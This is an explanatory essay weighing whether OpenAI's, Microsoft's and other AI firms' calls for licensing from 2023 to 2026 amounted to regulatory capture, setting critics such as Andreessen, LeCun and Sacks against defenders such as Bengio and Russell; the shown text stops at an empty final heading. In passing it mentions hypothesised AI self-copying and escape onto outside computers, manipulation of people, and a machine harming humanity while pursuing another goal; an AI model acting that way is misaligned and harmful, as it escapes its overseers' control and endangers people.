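# Whether AI companies' support for licensing was an attempt at regulatory capture

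## What the companies proposed in 2023 and what regulatory capture means

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee to require a government licence for the most powerful AI models. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT six months earlier and GPT-4, then its most capable model, in March. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, endorsed the request nine days later. Companies rarely ask for a regulator, and critics soon suspected that these companies wanted rules that they could afford to meet and their rivals could not. This is usually called regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its own regulation towards its interests and away from the public's. Defenders answered that the companies' leaders feared the technology they were building.

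Judging between them requires knowing what the companies asked for. They did not all ask for the same thing, and OpenAI's request changed from one document to the next.

### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Altman testified beside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience and a well-known critic of current AI systems. Altman gave the fullest version of his plan when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness which two or three rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. He proposed three, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He would create an agency that licenses any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. He would base safety standards on tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model must pass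 before release; his example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. He would also require audits by independent experts, in addition to checks by the company and the agency.

Kennedy then asked whether Altman would be qualified to run such a scheme. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to send the senator recommendations of people who could run it. Such offers are ordinary in Washington, but they are also a small example of what worries people about capture, since the company would be suggesting its own supervisors.

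Senator Lindsey Graham said that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from a commission, and he wanted an agency for AI with the same power to grant and withdraw licences. Altman agreed that the agency should be able to put a company out of business.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold for licensing should be. Altman said the easiest measure would be the amount of computation that goes into a model, with a limit that changes as algorithms improve. He preferred a threshold based on capability, and offhand he suggested two: a model that can persuade or manipulate people, and a model that can help create new biological agents. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked what a licensing scheme would look like, Altman said he wanted it not for what models could already do, but for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people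 can do. The persuasion threshold is an odd choice for that purpose, because read literally it might already have covered GPT-4. Earlier in the hearing, Altman had told Senator Josh Hawley that the ability of these models to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns, with an election a year away.

Senator Richard Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, could not recall large companies ever coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them". His surprise was reasonable, but the companies were making two different requests. IBM wanted what Montgomery called precision regulation, meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. The strictest rules would apply to the riskiest uses, companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with a machine, and for high-risk uses they would have to publish or attest to tests for bias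 and other effects. IBM did oppose licensing and a new agency, but not firmly. When Graham asked Montgomery whether the country needed a new agency, she said "I don't think so", but when Senator Cory Booker later asked if she could imagine the need for a specialised one, she said that she absolutely could. On whether AI tools should need a licence, she answered "some of them, potentially, yes".

Marcus went further than Altman. He called for a Cabinet-level organisation in the United States, an international agency, a safety review before wide release like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, and a monitoring body that could recall products already on the market. He had also complained in his opening statement that OpenAI had drifted from its founding mission and become largely beholden to Microsoft. Since the strongest case for prior approval that morning came from one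 of OpenAI's critics, support for licensing does not by itself show that someone is acting for the industry.

### What OpenAI put in writing

Altman's written proposal was milder than his spoken one. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities, together with incentives to comply. In his spoken opening, he had suggested licensing and testing. A registration rule would have let OpenAI train and release any model as long as it told the authority, whereas the rule Altman accepted from Graham would have let the authority stop it.

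The written testimony also differs on who sets the standards. Altman proposed that the government facilitate "multi-stakeholder processes", in which a broad range of experts and organisations would develop and update safety standards, evaluation requirements and disclosure practices. OpenAI would presumably have been one of those organisations. A third request was for licensing on a global scale. The softer wording could be a list of options offered early in a debate or a way for the company to leave room to settle for less.

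Six days after the hearing, Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). By superintelligence they meant future systems far more capable than AGI. They wanted something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to have authority over any AI effort above a threshold of capability or computing power. This body could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies might start by adopting parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. They also suggested a collective agreement to limit how much the capability of the most advanced AI systems grows each year.

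They wrote that companies and open-source projects (which publish their models for others to use) should be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences, audits or similar mechanisms, which they called burdensome. Altman had made the same point at the hearing, telling Senator Peter Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other companies in the lead.

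This exemption is the best evidence in the text against the simplest form of the capture charge. A licensing rule does not shut out a start-up that needs no licence, at least until the start-up comes close to the frontier. How far a threshold really protects small companies cannot be determined from the wording alone. But the exemption would also have covered the products OpenAI was then selling, because the text described the risks of existing systems as in line with those of other internet technologies. Critics emphasised this more once OpenAI's lobbying on the European Union's AI Act became public.

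### The other developers

Microsoft asked for more licensing than OpenAI did. In its blueprint of 25 May 2023, *Governing AI*, Microsoft endorsed Altman's call for licensing and supported a new regulator to carry it out. A developer of a "highly capable" model would give advance notice of large training runs, assess the model for dangerous capabilities, submit it to internal and external testing, and keep monitoring it after release. Like Altman, Microsoft preferred a threshold based on capability, but it suggested starting with one based on computing power because nobody yet knew how to define a capability threshold.

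It then added a second layer of licences, for the data centres that train and run such models. Operators would have to meet standards of cybersecurity, physical security and safety design. Microsoft is itself a large operator of data centres and had built the supercomputer on which OpenAI trained GPT-4, which raised the worry that developers would have to depend on it. Microsoft's answer was that they could choose from several licensed suppliers or qualify with facilities of their own. It also promised to help governments define the threshold and the requirements for a licence, and enforce the regime. Governments lacked the knowledge that companies at the frontier had, but the offer would also have involved a future licence-holder in every stage of writing the licence. The day Microsoft published the blueprint, Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency*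 (2023) noted fears that large corporations would shape such a regime for themselves.

Anthropic, a rival developer of frontier models, emphasized testing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the same Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 that AI might make biological weapons easier to produce within a few years. According to *The Future is Here*, an account of the hearing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, he wanted the government to secure the AI supply chain against bad actors and set up a testing and auditing regime for new and more powerful systems. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that he linked the two because he thought a secure American lead in chips and models would make it possible to impose strict standards on American companies without giving ground to adversaries.

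Google's position was closer to IBM's. In a May 2023 white paper, which Microsoft quoted with approval, Google recommended that governments direct each sector's regulators to update their existing oversight for AI.

| Company | What it asked for in 2023 | What the rule would cover |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Senate Judiciary Committee; Altman) | A new agency; licences (in writing, licences or registration); safety tests; independent audits | Models above a capability threshold, set higher than existing systems |
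| Microsoft (Microsoft) | A new regulator; licences for developing and deploying models; separate licences for data centres | "Highly capable" models and the data centres behind them |
| Anthropic (Crowell & Moring; BNN Bloomberg) | Testing and auditing; a secure supply chain | The most powerful new systems |
| Google (quoted by Microsoft) | Updated oversight by existing sector regulators | AI systems within each regulator's field |
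| IBM (Senate Judiciary Committee) | Disclosure and impact assessments; no new agency at first, some licences "potentially" | High-risk uses |

The two outright calls for licensing in the table come from companies with a shared financial interest, which is consistent with self-interest. But Google had at least as much to protect, and if a licence were an obvious way to protect it, one might expect Google to have asked for one too. Perhaps Google, with products in many industries, expected to do better with regulators it already knew. The companies' positions are weak evidence for any one theory of what they wanted.

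### Licences, registration, audits and liability

Participants in the debate often used these words loosely, and the differences decide how much a rule can do to a newcomer.

Under licensing, an activity is forbidden until a public authority permits it, and the authority can later withdraw its permission. Registration only requires a company to tell the authority what it is doing. An audit is an outside check of a company or a model against some standard. If failing the audit leads only to a published report, the company can carry on, but if a model that fails may not be released, the audit is in effect a licence. Anthropic's proposal could be either kind of audit. Under liability, a company doesn't need permission, but it can expect to pay damages in court if it causes harm.

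Hawley preferred liability because, he told the witnesses, a century of American history showed that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to regulate. He suggested that Congress instead create a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to sue the company. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps, for instance over misinformation produced in bulk. Courts are harder for one industry to capture than a specialist agency, but lawsuits come too late for the kind of disaster that Altman said licensing was meant to prevent.

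Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired the May hearing, eventually proposed both. They announced their joint framework on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) lists the framework's five parts: a licensing regime under an independent oversight body, legal accountability for harms, national security and international competition, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* explains that the framework would let people sue companies for privacy breaches, civil rights violations and other harms. AI companies could not invoke Section 230, which protects online platforms from liability for what their users post.

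Accounts of the senators' framework use different terms for the duty on developers. Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) describes a duty to register with the oversight body, while DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023) describes a licence to develop. The scope was clearer. In the wording that DailyAI reproduces, the senators meant the rule for "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and for models in high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Their example was a product OpenAI already had, whereas Altman had asked for a licence that would begin somewhere above it.

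Microsoft backed the senators anyway. Its president, Smith (2023), told the subcommittee on 12 September, in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, that the company supported the licensing regime and the independent body, though he wanted more thought about its effect on open-source models. He also favoured replacing Section 230 with something better suited to AI. The framework was an outline, and AGORA's entry for it in a database of AI policy documents, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), still listed it as a proposal, based on a copy from September 2024. Microsoft's support therefore counts only a little against the idea that it liked licensing only while the details were vague, because a company gives up very little by supporting an outline.

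### What would count as capture

The economist George Stigler set out the classic version of capture theory in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and has it designed for its own benefit, whereas the older view was that legislators impose it to protect the public. The state can give established companies things that the market will not: subsidies, fixed prices, restrictions on substitute products and, most relevant here, control over the entry of new rivals. Occupational licensing was one of his main examples. Someone who accepted Stigler's theory would not have shared Durbin's surprise, because the theory predicts that an established industry will ask for a licensing agency.

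The theory of regulatory capture predicts capture too easily. If every rule that an industry requests, or merely survives, counts as capture, the word no longer separates bad regulation from good regulation that happens to have industry support. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, a historian of economic policy, edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) partly in response to diagnoses they thought too quick. Under their demanding test, someone who alleges capture must first give a defensible account of the public interest in the case. They must then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about in a way that could plausibly have caused it.

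Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Capture is strong when the public would be better off with no regulation at all, and weak when the industry has taken some of the benefit but the rule still does more good than having no rule. An industry can capture policy by weakening rules that would otherwise bind it, as well as by raising barriers against rivals, the form Stigler described.

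People disagree about the first step of the test in the case of AI licensing. If frontier models could help someone build a biological weapon, a licence that keeps a few competitors out may benefit the public more than the lost competition harms it. If the models are closer to ordinary software, the same licence mostly harms the public by reducing competition. Two people can therefore agree about everything the companies did and still disagree about whether it was capture, because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

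No one could take the second step in 2023, because Congress had enacted no licensing law whose direction could be measured. The companies had made requests, and two senators had written an outline. That left the third step, intent and action. The companies' action is on record, but people dispute their intent. The charge of *attempted* capture needs only intent, since an attempt can fail.

Much of the argument over licensing confuses three questions: why the companies asked for it, what it would probably have done, and whether industry in fact shaped policy in its favour. The May hearing touched on all three. Sitting next to Altman, Marcus told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent physically". This testimony about motive carries some weight coming from a critic, although a person can be sincerely afraid and also have a commercial interest. Marcus had also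 warned of rules so heavy that "only the big players can do it", immediately after Altman had volunteered a similar warning that a company like OpenAI could handle a burden that a smaller one could not. Both were describing effects, which would depend on the rule's design, whatever the motives of those who asked for it. Hawley's complaint about a century of captured agencies concerned what happens to regulators after they are created, and in May 2023 there was no AI regulator to examine.

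## The view that licensing was meant to keep out competitors

Critics accused Altman of trying to shut out competitors on the day he testified. As Rowe (2023), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman Calls for AI Regulation in Senate Testimony*, reported, some of them thought he wanted to stop rivals from growing strong enough to overtake OpenAI, and so was pulling the ladder up behind him. Investors, AI researchers, free-market writers and a White House adviser have since made the same accusation. Put as strongly as possible, the argument runs:

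1. In the spring of 2023 OpenAI and its closest rivals led the market, but they had few advantages that would last.
2. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify them, were catching up at a tiny fraction of the cost.
3. A rich company with lawyers, safety staff and contacts in government can get a licence more easily than a start-up or a group of volunteers can.
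4. A licence would therefore have protected the leaders from competition, and asking for one served their interest whatever they said about it.
5. That is why they asked.

Most critics argue about the market and the rule, and treat the last step as obvious.

### The leaked Google memo

The best-known document about the market came from Google, where Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, circulated it to colleagues in early April 2023, according to Fortune (2023). The newsletter SemiAnalysis published a leaked copy on 4 May, twelve days before the hearing, under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023). "Moat" is the investor Warren Buffett's term for a lasting advantage that protects a company from its rivals.

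Sernau's argument began with LLaMA, Meta's language model, which leaked to the public in early March. After the leak, hobbyists no longer had to train a large model from scratch, which is the expensive part. They could instead adapt LLaMA with low-rank adaptation, which stores the changes to a model as the product of two much thinner tables of numbers. This makes the update up to several thousand times smaller, and Sernau put the cost of a typical update at about $100.

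Sernau listed the results week by week. Vicuna, a model with 13 billion parameters, cost $300 to train and reached "parity" with Google's chatbot Bard, although he called the comparison method suspect. Researchers at Berkeley asked people to compare their model Koala with ChatGPT, and people preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time. He concluded that Google could not expect people to pay for a restricted model when a free, unrestricted one was about as good.

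If Sernau was right, the leading companies had a reason to want laws that kept competitors out. But he did not mention regulation, and he advised Google to publish some of its own models and learn from the outsiders. He was only one employee, and Patel and Ahmad said they disagreed with him. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, later told The Verge in an interview carried by TechYes that he thought the memo was real but rejected its conclusions. The memo shows that someone inside a leading company feared open models, but it is not evidence that anyone at OpenAI asked for licensing because of them.

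Samuel Crombie, a former product manager at Microsoft AI, and Jack Nicastro, of the Foundation for Economic Education, made the charge of regulatory capture from nearly the opposite view of the market. In an essay for Econlib, they wrote that OpenAI needed tens of thousands of specialised chips at about $40,000 each, so even ten thousand would cost $400 million. They argued that this expense already makes it hard to enter the market and that a licensing agency would make it virtually impossible. They thought OpenAI was trying to keep its profits high both by improving its products, which also benefits customers, and by having the government reduce the number of competitors, which benefits only OpenAI. Economists call profit from the second method a rent.

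These two accounts of the competition are hard to reconcile. If someone with a laptop can compete, a licence for giant models would not cover that competitor. If entry takes hundreds of millions of dollars, a licence may add little to the cost. But one kind of rival fits both accounts: a rich company that pays for a large model and then gives it away, as Meta came to do. Meta could easily have afforded a licence, but it could not have recalled parameters it had already published or monitored how people used them. Microsoft's blueprint would have required developers to keep monitoring their models after release. The argument is therefore more convincing when it is about conditions that an open developer cannot meet than when it is about fees. Such conditions would also affect hobbyists, who depend on someone else to publish a large model first.

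### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle proposed a model of how such rules win support. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from them because the legal shops had to close for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, so the bootleggers did not have to argue for them in public. The two groups did not need to conspire or even meet, and the Baptists could be sincere.

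Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied the bootleggers-and-Baptists model to AI three weeks after Altman's testimony. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) compares supporters of AI regulation to supporters of Prohibition in the 1920s. In his account, the Baptists truly believe that AI threatens humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved vendors, protected from start-ups and open source. He repeated the comparison in a podcast interview the following month (Fortune, 2023).

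Andreessen added that the bootleggers usually win, because they are cynical operators and the Baptists are naive. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He wrote that the same banks are now much larger. This is a weak example, since banks grow for many reasons and he did not show that the law was one of them. But if he is right about the general pattern, the fears of people like Altman hardly matter, because sincere fear only helps the bootleggers hide their motives.

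Andreessen proposed letting large companies and start-ups build AI as fast as they could, with no protection from competition and no regulatory barriers to open source. That proposal depends on his view that the idea of an AI deciding to kill people is a "category error". Someone who thinks the danger is real could accept everything he wrote about bootleggers and still want licensing, just as a person can favour aircraft safety rules knowing that they suit Boeing. Andreessen partly conceded this, writing that questioning people's motives was not enough and that their arguments should be answered on the merits.

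The model is also hard to apply to Altman. Yandle's Baptists did not sell whisky, whereas the head of an AI company can both fear the product and profit from restricting it. Andreessen noticed that some of the believers were building AI. He suggested that they were boasting, and quoted John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer that some people "confess guilt to claim credit for the sin". He also wrote that anyone who received a salary or grant for warning about AI was probably a bootlegger. Believers can be explained away in so many ways that it is hard to see what evidence could count against the theory.

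### Ng and LeCun on open models

By the autumn of 2023, the accusation was common in Silicon Valley. The investor Bill Gurley attacked regulatory capture in AI in September (Mollman, 2023, *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*). Two prominent AI researchers made similar accusations in October, shortly before a British government summit on AI safety.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that two bad ideas, fear of human extinction and burdensome licensing, had combined into the "massively, colossally dumb idea" of requiring licences for AI (SiliconANGLE, 2023). According to Business Insider, he said that some large companies would rather not compete with open source and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He did not name the companies, and he said he favoured thoughtful regulation. His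 accusation goes further than Andreessen's, whose bootleggers only need to exploit a fear that other people already have. Ng accused the companies of producing the fear themselves, which is harder to prove, and he did not try to prove it in the interview.

Yann LeCun accused specific people by name. In a post of 29 October, which DailyAI reproduces, he wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He told Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two fellow pioneers of modern AI who had warned of its dangers, that they were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open research. His account matches the bootleggers and Baptists model, though he did not use the term. He also argued on public-interest grounds that if regulation killed open-source AI, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control the information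 that everyone receives.

Of the three executives, only Altman had asked Congress for a licensing agency, so LeCun was objecting to much more than licensing. He told the Financial Times that the companies wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", but also that they suffered from a "superiority complex" and believed that only they could be trusted to develop AI safely. These explanations are hard to reconcile, because an executive who really believes that is not using safety as a guise. He will want to keep other people away from the technology because he thinks it is dangerous, and he may not notice that this also benefits his company.

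### Sacks and the charge against Anthropic

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, which argued that too many people pretended AI could not threaten humanity (Axios, *New AI battle*, 2025). Sacks also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025).

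The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. Anthropic has also pointed to the exemptions for smaller developers in bills it supported, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Sacks was complaining about state laws, so his accusation has little bearing on why OpenAI wanted a federal licence in 2023.

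This view fitted better in 2026, when Amodei asked for something close to a licence. In June he proposed that the government test frontier models and be able to block or reverse the release of any that failed, a plan modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). Hassabis followed in July with a plan based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the body through which American brokerage firms police themselves. Companies would submit models to a new body for up to 30 days of review (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*). Independent experts would run it and the leading AI firms would fund it. The Trump administration was also considering an independent regulator (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top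 AI Models*).

Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, attacked these plans in August. He said that the talk of self-regulation hid a new government agency, which he called a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker, he said that models would wait in line for tests, China would win the race, and the scheme would "become pure regulatory capture". Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a DMV*, answered that licensing need not lead to capture and that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

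Sacks's complaints that approval would be slow and that it would protect Anthropic partly conflict. A queue for frontier models would first delay the companies at the frontier, including Anthropic. The delay would protect Anthropic only if its older models stayed on sale while its rivals waited. A 30-day review would give very little such protection, but the years of delay that Sacks expected, based on drug and aircraft approvals, would give a good deal. The funding of Hassabis's plan gave Sacks better grounds for suspicion, because the leading companies would pay the body that judged both them and their challengers.

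In September Amodei called for the leading companies to slow down together, with the government's help, and Sacks asked why they needed a law to do it (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). A month later, The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* gave a different account of how the companies would gain. According to the article, they lose money because each has to keep up with the others' spending on training. If they all slowed down, each could spend less without being overtaken, even if no newcomer were kept out.

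The magazine compared this to a plan by Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric during the Great Depression, to organise industry into associations that would keep prices high. Swope's plan covered only firms with at least 50 employees. The comparison weakens the standard defence of a threshold, which is that exempting small firms shows a scheme is harmless, because a cartel mainly needs the large ones. But the magazine allowed that Amodei might have benevolent intentions. Its suspicion that open models were his real target was a guess, as he had not mentioned them.

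In a Townhall column, Erick Erickson noted another omission: Amodei's September essay asked for audits but did not mention product liability. A large company can absorb the fixed cost of an audit more easily than a start-up can, whereas liability grows with the harm a product does. One might expect a company that cared only about safety to accept both, but an omission from one essay is weak evidence. Erickson also disclosed that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column, so its other claims, including those about the evaluators' ties to Anthropic, need to be checked against other sources.

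Amodei asked Congress for binding rules again on 30 November. Sacks replied that the regulatory capture "could not be more obvious", according to Freedom Bunker. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

### What a company's gain shows about its motive

The critics had interests too. Andreessen's firm, a16z, invests in AI start-ups and later built a political programme to defend new companies against established ones. In notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay, Alan Jacobs objected that Andreessen questioned everyone's motives except his own. LeCun (2023) told the Senate in *Testimony of Yann LeCun* that he was Meta's chief AI scientist, and The Decoder noted in *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* that Meta relied on open models such as LLaMA. Sacks made much of his fortune by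 investing in technology companies, according to Gizmodo. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) said it was convenient for accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, to claim that AI safety is a commercial tactic.

In their study of regulatory capture, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues questioned the sincerity of capture accusations that seem to serve the accuser, and cited Andreessen and LeCun as examples. Most of the policy experts they interviewed worried that industry would obtain weak rules or none at all. Those experts might see Andreessen's programme as closer to capture than Altman's.

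The critics may still be right about licensing, but gaining from a policy doesn't prove that someone supports it for that reason. If it did, Andreessen's investments would prove that he opposed licensing to protect them, and hardly anyone who knows the industry well could be trusted on the subject.

How much a company's gain from licensing shows about its motive depends on what the company would have done with a different motive. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that a company wants to keep out competitors and that it fears its own technology. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a company would ask for licensing 60% of the time if it had the first motive and 50% of the time if it had the second. The request then raises the probability of the first motive from 50% to only about 55%, or 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5). If a fearful company would ask only 10% of the time, the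 probability rises to about 86%. The calculation is simplified, because a company can have both motives, but it shows that critics who treat the request as strong evidence of the first motive must think a fearful company would probably have asked for something else. However, Marcus also wanted prior approval, and he had no frontier model to protect.

A critic can reply that 50% is too generous a starting point, because Stigler's theory gives some reason to suspect any established industry that asks for licences. This is fair, but the suspicion then comes from other industries' behaviour, and the request itself adds little to it.

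The terms a company asks for are more informative, because a company trying to keep out competitors would want different terms from one afraid of AI's dangers. OpenAI's threshold is hard to reconcile with the charge of regulatory capture, because it would have exempted every cheap model in Sernau's memo. A company that feared those models in May 2023 would have gained little from a rule that exempted them, unless it expected the threshold to fall or open models to reach it.

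## The view that the companies were worried about the risks

LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, but according to VentureBeat, he thought some of the leaders were "genuinely worried about existential risk", though wrong about it. When Ng told the Australian Financial Review that big technology companies were lying about the risks, LeCun joked that at least one company, his own, was not, and added that "lying" was not a word he had used.

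Defenders of the companies argue that the leaders were worried before they had a business to protect, that people who had no company of their own wanted similar rules, that the proposals spared small developers, and that businesses do not normally frighten the public about their own products. OpenAI also pointed to its unusual corporate structure, which limited how much its investors could earn.

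### Concern before the companies existed

In early 2015, before OpenAI was founded, Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. He wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that such a machine might wipe people out without hating them, while pursuing some other goal, much as people kill bacteria when they wash their hands.

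Altman's second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, proposed how to address the risks. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) covered the proposal that March. Altman wrote that technology is often over-regulated, but that every government should regulate machine intelligence and that the United States would need a new agency to do it. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Past a certain checkpoint, the rules could require developers to work only on computers cut off from networks, have a person approve each round of self-improvement, and submit parts of their code to outside review.

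Altman's 2015 posts did not mention licences, but they did propose a new agency, outside checks and stricter duties past a checkpoint, which make up most of what he proposed to the Senate in 2023. He therefore cannot have invented these ideas in 2023 to deal with the cheap open models that worried Sernau at Google. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence*, a commentary on OpenAI's plans, compared the 2015 posts with the company's later principles and concluded that Altman was sincere.

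Amodei was also working on AI risk years before he co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Altman thanked him "especially" for reading drafts of the 2015 posts, and Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). The paper set out five research problems in preventing accidents, meaning unintended harm, such as harm caused by giving a system the wrong objective. Because the paper is about engineering, it is evidence that he worried about AI, but not that he wanted AI to require government approval.

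Critics can answer that Altman gained a commercial interest soon after he voiced his concern, since he co-founded OpenAI before the end of 2015. In his second post, he hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and he asked for plenty of research funding for groups that complied. He was about to start an AI laboratory, and presumably counted himself among the good guys.

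His fear may also have faded. In an interview shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November 2023, Altman said he did not think everyone was going to go extinct. His 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction, and the only drawback it specified was disruption to the labour market. He may have learned something reassuring, or the subject may have become awkward for a company seeking customers and investors. The 2015 posts therefore support only the narrow conclusion that Altman did not come to believe in the danger in order to protect OpenAI.

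### Support from people without a company

Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, testified beside Amodei at the Senate hearing of 25 July 2023. Neither Bengio nor Russell ran an AI company. Bengio called for licences for people and organisations, with standard duties to evaluate and reduce potential harm, independent audits, and limits on systems with unacceptable risks. Russell supported licensing, a national agency, third-party testing and an international body.

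Bengio and Russell, like Marcus two months earlier, asked for prior approval even though they had no model to sell. Their support makes the companies' request weaker evidence that the companies wanted to exclude rivals.

They also wanted things that the companies might not have liked. Russell proposed that the government force companies to withdraw systems that broke the rules. He said this could put a company out of business, which would give it a strong reason to understand how its systems worked. Bengio wanted the organisations that defend humanity against a rogue AI to be non-profit. Amodei's request at the hearing was firmer than the phrase "testing and auditing" suggests. He said that new models should have to pass a battery of safety tests "before they can be released to the public at all", which was in effect a request for licensing.

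Hinton's departure from Google gave the defenders a different kind of evidence. He left in spring 2023 and said he had done so to speak freely about the risks of AI, according to CNN's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers*. When Ng suggested that large companies were creating the fear of extinction, Hinton replied on X that his departure was "a datapoint that does not fit this conspiracy theory", Business Insider reported.

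In a later podcast interview, described in Storyboard18's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton slams Big Tech for downplaying existential risks*, Hinton called it "a myth" that he had to leave Google to tell the truth. He said he left because he was 75 and could no longer program well, though leaving might let him talk more freely. His resignation was therefore less of a sacrifice than it first appeared. But he kept warning about AI after he stopped working for a company that could benefit, and his reply to Ng does not depend on why he retired. In October 2023 he and Bengio joined 22 other experts in proposing that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, which would have been expensive for the companies.

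Ng responded by pointing to how others use such warnings, telling the Australian Financial Review that fear of extinction had been "a weapon for lobbyists", according to LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*. A lobbyist can quote Bengio without believing him, in the way Yandle's bootleggers use the Baptists. The independent scientists' concern is therefore good evidence that companies did not manufacture the fear and that an honest person could want licensing, but it does not show why OpenAI wanted it.

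Hassabis, who did have a company to protect, told CNBC two days after LeCun's post that he disagreed with most of it and that Google DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture, according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. The risks he listed were present harms such as misinformation and bias, misuse by bad actors, and the long-term difficulty of controlling very capable systems. He wanted to start discussing regulation early and not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

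His denial proves little, since an executive who wanted regulatory capture would deny it too. His comments on misuse are more useful, because he described the problem as a question of who has access to the technology. Someone with that worry will be suspicious of open-weight models even without a commercial reason to dislike them.

Nearly three years later, Hassabis was still arguing for oversight. He spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of rival laboratories before he published his plan for a standards body, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). These briefings show persistence, but they also resemble typical lobbying.

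### The exemption for small developers

OpenAI's proposal to exempt developers below a high threshold fits a view Altman had held for years. In 2015 he thought that a "lone wolf in a garage" might build superhuman AI, but that a group of very smart people with a lot of resources was more likely to. If he was right, exempting small developers would add little risk.

Critics can reply by citing OpenAI's own post on superintelligence, in which Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the cost of building it falls each year and the number of people trying is rising rapidly. If so, a fixed threshold would cover more developers every year, and a start-up exempt in 2023 might need a licence by the time it became a serious competitor. Defenders would say the rule should work this way, because a dangerous model is no safer when a small company builds it.

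### Danger as advertising

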